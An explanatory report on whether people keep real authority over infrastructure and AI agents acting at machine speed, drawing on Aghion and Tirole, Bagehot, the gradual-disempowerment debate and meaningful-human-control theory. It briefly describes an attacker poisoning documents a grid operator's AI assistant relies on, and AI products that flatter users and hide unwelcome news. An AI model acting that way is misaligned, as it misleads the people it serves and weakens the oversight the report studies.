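# Human authority over infrastructure that acts at machine speed

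## The question and its terms

Machine-speed infrastructure is any system that a society depends on and whose actions take effect too fast, or in too great a number, for people to review each one. Parts of electricity grids, stock exchanges, telecommunications networks and air defences meet this definition. AI agents (programs that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on their own) also meet it once a society relies on them for enough of its business. Someone, such as a minister, regulator, commander or board, is still answerable for each of these systems. The question is whether those who keep the legal right to decide also keep real influence over what happens.

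In an invented case, the energy minister of a mid-sized country is legally responsible for the national grid. Software rebalances the grid about 6,000 times an hour by raising output at one power station, cutting it at another, drawing on batteries, and occasionally disconnecting a factory whose contract allows it. Each morning the minister receives a two-page summary and signs an authorisation for the next 24 hours, so one signature covers about 144,000 actions. The law lets her refuse to sign, but she never has, and nobody on her staff knows what would happen to the grid by noon if she did.

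The minister has formal authority, the recognised legal or constitutional right to decide. Practical authority is actual influence over what happens, with or without that right, and her signature does not show whether she has any. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew the same distinction within firms and other organisations, between "the right to decide" and effective control over decisions, which they called real authority. In their model a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but does so only when she knows enough to prefer something else. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because an uninformed choice of her own would probably be worse. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for an uninformed superior and does not mean that anyone has neglected a duty. The subordinate in the model has private interests, such as a career. Balancing software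 has none, but the argument still applies because the target its designers gave it can differ from what the minister wants.

Philosophers use "practical authority" in another sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a practical authority is one whose directives give people reasons to act, as opposed to a doctor, say, whose judgement gives them a reason to believe something. The same entry describes de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule. Neither idea fits the grid software, which shapes what happens even though nobody thinks it has a right to be obeyed.

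The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory, where authority is a right to command and not just the power to compel. In this report, a sovereign decision is one that belongs to whoever holds the final right to decide on behalf of a political community. The minister exercises a share of that right under a statute, while the company that wrote her software has no such share, however much it influences the result. "Digital sovereignty" often refers instead to where a country's data is stored and which country's courts have jurisdiction over it. A country could store all its grid data domestically and still have a minister with no influence over decisions about the grid.

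### Where a person stands

An approval gate is a point at which an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. When every action has to pass such a gate, the person is in the loop. A person on the loop watches the system act and can stop it, but if they do nothing, the action goes ahead. With a pre-set rule, a person decides in advance and a machine later applies that decision without further approval.

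The invented grid contains all of these. The minister's signature is a gate, but the minister signs only once a day, for everything the grid will do that day. The engineers in the control room are on the loop. Factories lose power in an order fixed by a pre-set rule, which a committee adopted two winters ago. So the claim that "a human is in the loop" on this grid would be true only in the sense that the minister approves each day's actions as a whole, since no one approves them individually.

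Practitioners expect more of this mixing. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all respondents agreed that in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop as confidence grows. One respondent, discussing the energy industry, supported human approval "wholeheartedly" but in the same answer described gradually releasing the human from that role once the system had earned trust. These forecasts give little indication of whether the remaining supervision will be effective.

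### Speed and volume

Machine-speed systems can escape human review through speed, when an action is over before anyone can look at it, or through volume, when a person could review any one action but not all of them. The two problems are worth separating because their remedies differ, but complaints about these systems tend to treat them as one. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), an essay on handing judgement to AI agents, describes decisions that happen in milliseconds and in the thousands as a single failure of oversight.

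Suppose that most of the grid's adjustments wait a minute before they take effect, and that an engineer needs ten seconds to check one. Checking all 6,000 adjustments in an hour would take 17 engineers at a time, or about 50 over three shifts. That is expensive, but a government could pay for it, or could have a smaller team check a sample and the largest adjustments. Now suppose that a power station fails and the software has a fifth of a second to disconnect enough demand to keep the rest of the grid running. No number of engineers could check that action in time. A human could influence the outcome only if the software could act more slowly, or if someone could make the decision in advance or reverse the effect afterwards.

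Aghion and Tirole likewise treat overload and urgency as separate reasons why a superior loses control to a subordinate. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a "speed-oversight gap" in which systems outpace monitoring and approval, so that some actions go unobserved or cannot be reversed. This is closer to the pure speed problem. Hiring more people does not fully solve the problem of volume either. A series of steps can do harm even though each one looks harmless, and seventeen engineers who each see a seventeenth of the queue may be less likely to notice than one who sees the whole queue.

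How fast is too fast depends on the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo an action's effect. If software charges a battery by mistake, the error can be corrected a minute later. If it cuts power to a hospital whose generator then fails, the harm may be irreversible. For the system as a whole, the corresponding concept is the power to withdraw, which is the ability to switch the system off, or take back its task, without unacceptable harm. If the country has let go of the engineers who could balance the grid by hand, the minister can still refuse to sign, but refusing will cause a blackout.

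The issue counts as a catastrophic risk partly because errors can spread before anyone intervenes. Thapa and colleagues concede that the evidence is sparse, but warn that failures passing through shared software may spread at the speed of automation, whereas physical failures used to take hours and gave operators time to respond. Authority may also be hard to recover once lost, which is the concern of the literature on gradual disempowerment. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to such a loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

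### What a human approval is worth

Nobody in this debate proposes that the minister read 144,000 log entries. The disagreement is over what her yes, or anyone's, contributes.

One answer is that a final approval gate is enough. In its strong form, this view requires human approval only when an action is about to become irreversible or is otherwise grave, and the system stops if approval does not come. Burak Oktenli's 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point takes this position on weapons. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports a civilian version, in which the operator of a software project let AI agents write the code and do much of the technical review. The operator personally decided what entered production and what became a lasting part of the project's instructions, and kept production data out of the agents' reach. This gave the operator control over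 what took effect without having to inspect every line. Even a veto that nobody has exercised for years may still influence what is proposed, because whoever prepares proposals learns what will be rejected.

The case study covers only one operator on one project. Bringing in another AI reviewer "moved rather than removed part of the oversight problem", because the operator then had to judge what that reviewer had examined and how far to rely on it. The grid is a harder case. Stopping when no human has approved the action is a safe default for a missile launch, but it may cause a blackout when the action is disconnecting demand to save a failing grid.

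A rival view holds that a gate counts for nothing by itself and that what matters is meaningful oversight, which requires someone with the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control over AI, says oversight usually fails when organisations keep a human in the process but make scrutiny impossible through haste, lack of access to the underlying data, or a culture that values speed over checking. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight" and adds that reviewers also need the right incentives. Even a well-informed engineer has a reason not to use what she knows if she will have to explain every delay to an angry superior. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) likewise defines oversight as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, which the terms "in the loop"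 and "on the loop" only partly describe. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, raises the same concern about legislation, asking whether the human involvement that several European Union laws require is meaningful or merely symbolic.

The conditions view can explain why the same gate works in one place and fails in another, and it gives an institution something to repair. But after any failure, a defender can find a condition that was missing, so the view is testable only if someone states the conditions beforehand and then checks whether reviewers who meet them catch errors that other reviewers miss. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* asks for roughly this when it calls for "explicit tests of reviewing power". It may also be impossible for any arrangement to meet the conditions, as with the fifth-of-a-second decision on the grid, which no reviewer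 has time to review.

The most pessimistic view is that sign-off tends to become ceremonial whatever the organisation intends. A sign-off is ceremonial when the approval is recorded but the signer would almost never have refused, whatever was submitted. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, argues that either a deployment slows to human speed, which competition prevents, or the human in the loop becomes ceremonial. Its example is a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. An eight-hour shift would allow about 29 seconds for each.

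Automation bias and approval fatigue both push in this direction. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests, and it would set in even if the requests came from human colleagues. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker has corrupted the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The human operator has the power to refuse but, short of time and tired of alerts, approves the action because it looks like normal procedure.

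*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) presents the most serious version of the ceremonial view, one that does not assume people are tired or credulous. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. Whoever filters the records and drafts the decisions gains *potestas*, while *auctoritas* stays where it was. Once a minister can approve a polished draft with less effort than it takes to reconstruct the facts behind it, depending on the draft is rational, and the dependence lasts. On this account, better training would not solve the problem; checking would have to become easier, or someone would have to enforce it.

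The fact that the minister has signed every proposal doesn't establish that her signature is ceremonial. If the software is good, nearly all its proposals deserve approval, so a careful reviewer would have much the same record as a careless one. The two differ in how they respond to a bad proposal, and the record can show that difference only if bad proposals came up and somebody recognised them.

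On all three views, human authority has to be exercised at or near the moment of action. A fourth possibility is that delegation under pre-set rules is itself a full exercise of that authority. Legislatures have always decided in general terms and left the application to others. A minister who settles in advance which customers lose power first, with engineers to consult and a parliament to question her, has arguably decided more than one who approves a prompt during the emergency. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026) accepts this for military and commercial satellites. It argues that at machine speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis", and that the remedy is to specify it well and to name in advance who may override the result and who must answer for it.

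*Delegation Without Living Governance* objects that nobody can write rules for decisions they cannot foresee. It argues that a chief executive who sets a strategy has only nominal authority if a system carries it out through thousands of small choices that no one reviews. How far this objection applies depends on how much the rule leaves open. A rule that lists the order in which factories lose power fixes the outcome, so the machine's speed does not reduce the authority of the person who wrote it. An instruction to keep the grid stable at the lowest cost leaves the choice of whom to disconnect to the software, even though a minister who signs it has the same formal authority as if she had signed the list.

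## How practical authority can leave an office that keeps its title

In the United Kingdom, a bill that Parliament has passed still needs the monarch's final approval, called royal assent, before it becomes law. The monarch keeps the right to refuse. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, its official guide to procedure, dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* describes the step today as a formality.

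The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the best-known account of offices that keep their titles after losing practical authority. *The English Constitution* (first published in 1867; 2001 edition) opens with a chapter called *The Cabinet*, which divides old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient one. Elsewhere in the book, Bagehot wrote that the Queen had no veto and would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her.

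According to Bagehot, the Crown lost its practical authority in stages. A century before he wrote, it had lost its say over policy but still chose the ministers, so Robert Walpole had to manage the palace as well as Parliament. By the 1860s Parliament in effect chose the ministers too, though traces of the old power remained. William IV's favour, for instance, had made Lord Melbourne, then only one of several rivals, head of his party. No statute ever abolished the Crown's veto. Bagehot described a constitution of "connected outward sameness, but hidden inner change", in which people keep repeating phrases that were true in their fathers' time but no longer are.

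Royal assent became ceremonial because monarchs lost the power to refuse it safely, not because they lacked time or information. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Parliament now passes a few dozen Acts in a typical year. A conscientious monarch could read them all, but vetoing a bill would defy ministers who answer to the House of Commons and put the monarchy itself at risk.

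Even Queen Anne's refusal of the Scottish Militia Bill in 1708 is weak evidence that she had practical authority over legislation. According to Wikipedia's *Scottish Militia Bill*, she acted on her ministers' advice after a French invasion fleet set out for Scotland and they began to fear that the new militia would be disloyal. The Globalist, an online magazine, argues that the refusal helped Parliament to reverse a decision it already regretted. Neither a recorded refusal nor a long run of approvals is therefore enough to prove whether the person giving them had influence.

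The Crown clearly lost something, but it is harder to say that the country did, because the power went to other people. Bagehot's Cabinet was a committee that the legislature chose to run the government. The Commons could dismiss the Cabinet, and the Cabinet could dissolve the Commons and appeal to the voters (in 1867 still a minority of adults). It met in secret and ordinarily kept no official minutes, so outsiders knew little about how it reached its decisions, though they could still remove it.

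Bagehot also thought that the ceremony was useful. In *The Monarchy*, the book's second chapter, he argued that most people found monarchy easier to understand than any other kind of government. The dignified parts attracted loyalty, which the efficient parts then used: "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." In the invented grid, factories and households could similarly be more willing to accept what the balancing software does because the energy minister has signed for it. But Victoria attracted loyalty for a Cabinet that Parliament could remove. The minister's signature might instead win acceptance for a supplier's design choices, which no voter knows about and which her own department may be unable to change.

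### Approving without checking

Unlike the monarch, the minister could refuse a bad proposal without being punished, but she has difficulty recognising one. Aghion and Tirole built their model around this second way of losing practical authority.

A principal has the right to choose one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and at least one would harm her badly, so she will not pick at random. She investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. An agent investigates at the same time and succeeds with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent says. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. The agent therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − E)e.

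Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time. When the principal is informed 80% of the time, the agent decides in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. When she is informed only 5% of the time, he decides in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases, even though her legal authority is unchanged and she still signs the decisions.

How much she loses from this depends on what Aghion and Tirole call the congruence parameter, α. If her own favourite project would bring her a profit of B, the agent's favourite brings her αB on average. In the simplest version of the model, where only two projects are worth considering, α is the probability that she and the agent have the same favourite. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The table gives this gain for a congruent agent and a much less congruent one, with e held at 0.9.

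| Principal informed (E) | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Principal's gain if α = 0.9 | Principal's gain if α = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 96.2% of B | 85.4% of B |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 90.5% of B | 63.5% of B |
| 20% | 72% | 8% | 84.8% of B | 41.6% of B |
| 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 82.0% of B | 30.7% of B |

A principal who gives up nearly all her practical authority loses about a seventh of her gain with a congruent agent and almost two thirds with a less congruent one. The agent makes the same share of decisions in both cases, so the principal cannot tell from that share alone whether she should worry.

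Holding e constant is a simplification. In the full model, an agent who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so e rises as E falls, and a human deputy's share of the decisions would rise faster than in the table. Software does not investigate less when it is likely to be overruled, so a constant e probably fits the grid better than it fits the firms that Aghion and Tirole had in mind.

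The model also explains why a principal checks less as her agent improves. She investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9, that is 0.19B for the congruent agent and 0.73B for the other. A minister with good software therefore has a sound reason to stop looking at it closely. But Aghion and Tirole assume she knows α. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is 0.3, she will check about as little as a minister with good software would, and checking is the main way she could have discovered her mistake.

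Even an uninformed principal can sometimes retain some control. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that complete rubber-stamping depends on the payoffs they chose. If one of the serious projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is a different one. A minister who could never compare 6,000 adjustments an hour might still insist on proof that no hospital is on the list of customers the software may disconnect. Final approval therefore has some value even when the person giving it knows little, but only if she can verify the proof with little effort and doesn't have to settle for the supplier's assurance.

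They also consider an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the action afterwards at a cost, c. She intervenes only when she would gain more than c by doing so. In their example, c lies between a low stake and a high one, so she lets minor mistakes stand and reverses serious ones. If c rose above the high stake, she would never intervene, although she would still have the right to. This is roughly the position of the British monarch, who might lose the throne by using the veto. It would also be the minister's position if switching off the software meant a national blackout.

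### When the state needs fewer people

Aghion and Tirole's model describes a single decision, so it leaves open whether, over the years, principals will tend to become less informed and decisions harder to reverse. According to two later arguments, they will, or at least societies that rely on algorithms should expect it.

*The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher John Danaher, examines government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. Danaher starts from the view that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms may produce better decisions by methods that no human can follow, so a society that used them would lose some legitimacy in exchange for better results. He distinguishes hiddenness, where someone keeps the workings secret, from opacity, where people could not follow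 the workings even with full access, and he regards opacity as the deeper threat. He doubts that societies will resist such useful systems, and he also doubts that human review or better-equipped reviewers will fully solve the problem.

By this distinction, Bagehot's Cabinet was hidden but not opaque, because any of its members could have explained a decision to Parliament. Danaher's argument will not persuade someone who judges governments purely by their results, but Danaher identifies a loss that the congruence parameter, α, does not measure. A principal with α = 1 gets everything she wants but may be unable to explain any of it to the public.

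*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system trying to seize power. In its account, governments serve their populations partly because of elections, but it puts at least as much weight on governments' need for people. A state needs taxpayers, workers, soldiers and clerks, and even a totalitarian one needs people to staff its security forces, who may refuse an order. Governments that wanted educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

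The paper then supposes that AI systems can do most of this work. Tax revenue comes from the profits of automated firms, autonomous systems do much of the policing and fighting, and software drafts and interprets the law. The government could still choose to employ people, but it would no longer have to.

A country that relies on human officers, regulators and planners may fall behind a competitor that automates their work, and automated administration is likely to be cheaper in the long run. Rulers have a further motive to automate, because software does not build a rival faction or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Officials' ability to do so was a check on rulers that protected everyone else, and automation removes it.

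Politicians then come to depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Officials who want to examine an AI system's reasoning may need another AI system to do it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the probability that the principal becomes informed, and e is the same probability for the agent. Here E falls because finding things out for herself has become harder for the principal, while e rises. Kulveit and colleagues write that humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty", and elections would go on as before.

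In the last step, the power to withdraw tasks from machines fades. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which can happen well before the machines are ready. Their point is about labour markets, but it applies equally to grid engineers and tax inspectors. A government that wanted its tasks back would need people who had never learned to do them, and citizens who tried to force it to act might face security systems able to predict a protest and shut it down. Taxing automated firms to support people who have lost their wages could make matters worse, because those people would come to depend on the state when it no longer depends on them.

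Each step is plausible on its own, but the evidence for the whole sequence is mostly analogy. The main example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and is less answerable to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Norway, an obvious counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. The example also supports only half of the argument. It gives some reason to expect that a population could lose influence over its government, but hardly any to expect that leaders would lose influence over the machinery of the state, since the rulers of oil monarchies usually control it firmly.

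### Whether leaders would lose control

That gap is the main target of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique that drew replies from some of the paper's authors. The critic accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their leverage, but expects power to end up with a few people. If AI systems do what their owners want, the critic asks, why would the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies let control slip away when they would have honest and very capable advisers to warn them?

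The critic goes further and argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned system could increase people's effective control of their situation, because the system would be more competent and less selfish than they are. The table above partly supports this. A principal who is informed 5% of the time and has no agent gets 5% of B. With an agent, she gets 82% if he is congruent and 30.7% if he is not. She decides almost nothing when she delegates, but she is much better off by her own standards.

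This result depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that α is positive. The agent's favourite project may be a poor one for the principal, but on average it leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. If the average proposal did harm, an uninformed principal should refuse everything. Calling a system "well-aligned" means claiming that α is high, and somebody has to be in a position to know that. α also has to stay high, and Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that a system built around the values of one period may go on applying them after the public has changed its mind.

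Kulveit replied to the critic by asking whom the government's systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, the humans at the top end up approving what the institution's systems produce. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. The critic answered that office-holders would foresee the first outcome and adjust the systems' goals, and that a system loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Neither side settled the point. An office-holder could order such a correction, but she would have to understand it well enough to specify it, and the institution would have to be able to carry it out.

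Another of the paper's authors argued that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler could accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for the next hundred years and leaves his AI in charge afterwards. Rulers who refused such bargains might fall behind those who accepted, so even far-sighted rulers would be under pressure to accept. The same author expects safer systems to perform noticeably worse. If so, competition could prevent people from using a solution that already exists. These replies shift the argument from whether machines obey to how fierce the competition will be. The critic thinks that a handful of governments and companies could coordinate, but no one in the exchange had evidence to settle the question.

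Kulveit also questioned why formal power should be expected to keep turning into real power, again using the British Crown as his example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still bears the king's title and descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, citing the execution of Charles I, the overthrow of James II and the fate of Louis XVI in France, and concluded that the true parallel would be a violent takeover by AI. The objection has some force, because Parliament wanted the king's power and fought for it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that can happen without anyone seeking that power. British history shows that a title can survive the loss of the power behind it, but Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal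 is a better model of losing power without a rival.

The critic's other main argument is that most of the work on this problem can wait. A sudden takeover might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it, but a gradual loss of influence would happen in public. People would then understand the problem better than they can now, have powerful AI to help them respond, and have every incentive to act.

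A slow change can still be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services than before, so the usual indicators would all be reassuring. The critic also tried to make the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In it, people prefer AI products that flatter them, companies stop selling the ones that deliver unwelcome news, and people never get the warning. One reply to the critique observed that political leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

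Sahoo argues that correction also fails because the capacity to correct wears away in the meantime. In his simulation, human institutions pass the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with them. He chose the equations and settings himself, so these figures illustrate his argument and are not a forecast. Correction works if evidence of trouble grows faster than the difficulty of taking the task back. A grid operator could test this by running part of the network by hand every year and recording how it went. A whole state has no equivalent test, and the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes, are proposals for future measurement.

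Leaders may not have much control to lose. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions made in the executive branch. Another commenter on the critique noted that medieval kings, whatever their nominal powers, ruled at the pleasure of their lords. If office-holders have always approved most things unread, software may change little for them.

Kulveit accepts the premise, writing in the same exchange that the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its master. But he and his colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. If leaders never steered the state by themselves, something else must have kept it tolerable. They suggest it was the many people who carry out orders, who interpret laws with some discretion, object to bad instructions and occasionally refuse them. On this view, the minister should be compared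 with a predecessor who understood the grid no better than she does but gave orders to fifty engineers. Any of those engineers could have told the predecessor that an order was dangerous, and if enough of them had refused to carry it out, it would not have taken effect.

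## What human control requires, and how much time it takes

An engineer who can object to a dangerous order protects the public only if she recognises the danger and can object in time. Diplomats and campaigners who wanted to limit autonomous weapons made a similar demand when they called for "meaningful human control". The phrase won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

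Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything. Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action when the process behind it is their own and would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines working together, and arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

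Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does depends on how it would have acted if the facts had been different, for example whether it would have detected children at the target and held back. A good record is not enough to show this. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did it by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

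Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible because the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

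### Control without an approval gate

Neither condition requires approval. The people whose reasons the system tracks can be legislators or designers as well as operators, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control without being close to the action in time or space. They therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who say that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Their civilian example is the collision-avoidance system on an airliner. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to it by default but can override it in some circumstances. Much of the pilot's responsibility is to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

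The standard is still demanding. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the enemy's chances of tampering with it, and whether anyone could switch it off quickly. The authors doubt that official procedures alone will enable commanders to make these judgments. Meeting the standard also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is guilty because of that control.

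Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do it. Their answer is four conditions, all of them necessary:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
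- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which interventions exist and what each would do.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out, which rules out someone who is exhausted or too bored to pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and weighs it properly against other interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

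Both accounts can be tested on the invented grid. One evening a power station fails, and within a fifth of a second the software disconnects the customers at the top of a list that a committee adopted two winters ago. One of those customers is a dialysis clinic, which moved in last spring to a building that was still a warehouse when the committee met. The software still uses the warehouse's contract code.

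The system fails on tracking. The committee meant to spare places where losing power would endanger lives, but the software responds to a code that no longer matches that reason, as the classifier responded to snow. If the software consulted an up-to-date register of medical sites, the clinic's arrival would have changed what it did, and the system could pass without anyone approving the disconnection. It may also fail on tracing, because no one person may have all the necessary understanding. Suppose the committee's chair knows she will be blamed for a bad disconnection but believes the software checks how each building is used. The supplier's programmer knows it reads only the code but thinks the choice of customers is none of his business.

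The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set give different results for different people.

| Condition | Duty engineer during the disconnection | Committee while drawing up the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | None, because the action is over too soon | Yes, it can remove any customer |
| Epistemic access | None in time to help | Partial: it knows the customers but not how the software identifies them |
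| Self-control | Yes, if alert | Yes |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes, unless members are protecting their own firms |

The engineer cannot oversee this action effectively, however skilled she is, but the committee can come much closer. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight and say their definition fits many roles besides the person at the controls, so their account also allows for control exercised in advance. But a committee could meet all four conditions when it adopted the list, and the list could still be wrong two years later. Tracking is better at exposing this problem because it concerns what the system would do now.

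The minister has causal power, since she can refuse to sign, but she lacks epistemic access because nobody can tell her what refusing would do to the grid by noon. Under Sterz and colleagues' formula, she is not morally responsible for the day's adjustments, although the law makes her answerable for them. Tracing is one possible way to hold her to account. If she had months to find out what a refusal would do and never asked, her responsibility goes back to that failure.

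For slower actions, where the engineer has time, the engineer's self-control and intentions matter more. Sterz and colleagues note that having to report every override can discourage overrides, and that an overseer who is also a manager may have targets that conflict with reducing risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of job design, adds that a more satisfying job may encourage the right intentions, though designers may be unable to stop someone with bad ones.

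People who are given a role but no real choice may also feel less ownership of the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These results describe feelings rather than performance, but they matter for tracing, which depends on someone accepting responsibility for the system's actions.

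The weak point of the four conditions is the word "sufficient", which appears in the definitions of causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. For machine-speed systems, part of the answer can be calculated.

### Two limits set by time

A review has to finish before the action becomes irreversible. The time it takes includes waiting for a free reviewer, noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding, and getting the veto to take effect. More staff can shorten the wait but do little to speed up the other steps, because one person still has to understand the action before anyone can sensibly refuse it. If a proper check takes 90 seconds and an action is final after two seconds, no number of reviewers can complete the check in time to veto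 it.

The other limit is capacity. Even when every action can wait, the share that people can review is at most

(reviewers ÷ seconds per review) ÷ (actions per second).

Suppose that in stormy weather the grid software makes 12,000 adjustments an hour, and that a proper check takes 90 seconds instead of the ten seconds allowed earlier. One reviewer can check 40 adjustments an hour, so six can check 240, or 2% of the total. If better screens halved the time to 45 seconds, the six could check 4%. At 90 seconds each, checking every adjustment would take 300 people working at once, or 900 over three eight-hour shifts.

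Even these figures understate the staff needed, because they assume that nobody rests and that a new case arrives the moment a reviewer finishes the last one. In practice, adjustments come in bursts. A staff of 300 with no slack would build up a queue during each burst and have no spare time to clear it, so some actions would become irreversible before anyone reviewed them. Reviewing everything in time would therefore take well over 300 people.

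Slowing the system down eases both limits. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the overseer reduce how fast a system produces outputs. Halving the rate would double the share that reviewers can check. If the software can also delay each action, reviewers have more time to stop it. Neither measure helps with emergency disconnections, which have to be fast.

### How fast people are

The shortest relevant time is that of a simple reaction, in which a person makes one known response to one expected signal. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. Participants had practised, had nothing else to do, and did not have to decide whether to press. Even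 so, both figures are longer than the 200 milliseconds in which the invented grid has to disconnect its customers.

Taking over from a machine takes longer. The best data come from research on automated driving, where a driver who has been doing something else must take back control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). They measured the time from the warning, or from the event on the road if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

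Much of that spread reflects how much time drivers had. Those given longer took longer, using the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time does not prove that they needed it. Other differences better reflect how quickly drivers can take over. In studies that compared both conditions, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A warning by sound instead of by sight alone saved about 1.4 seconds, although only a handful of studies tested this.

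Average transition times are a poor basis for a safety margin. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions come from the outliers. The trade publication EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for transitions without an emergency. Martens and Zhang also stress that the analysis measured how soon drivers intervened, not how well.

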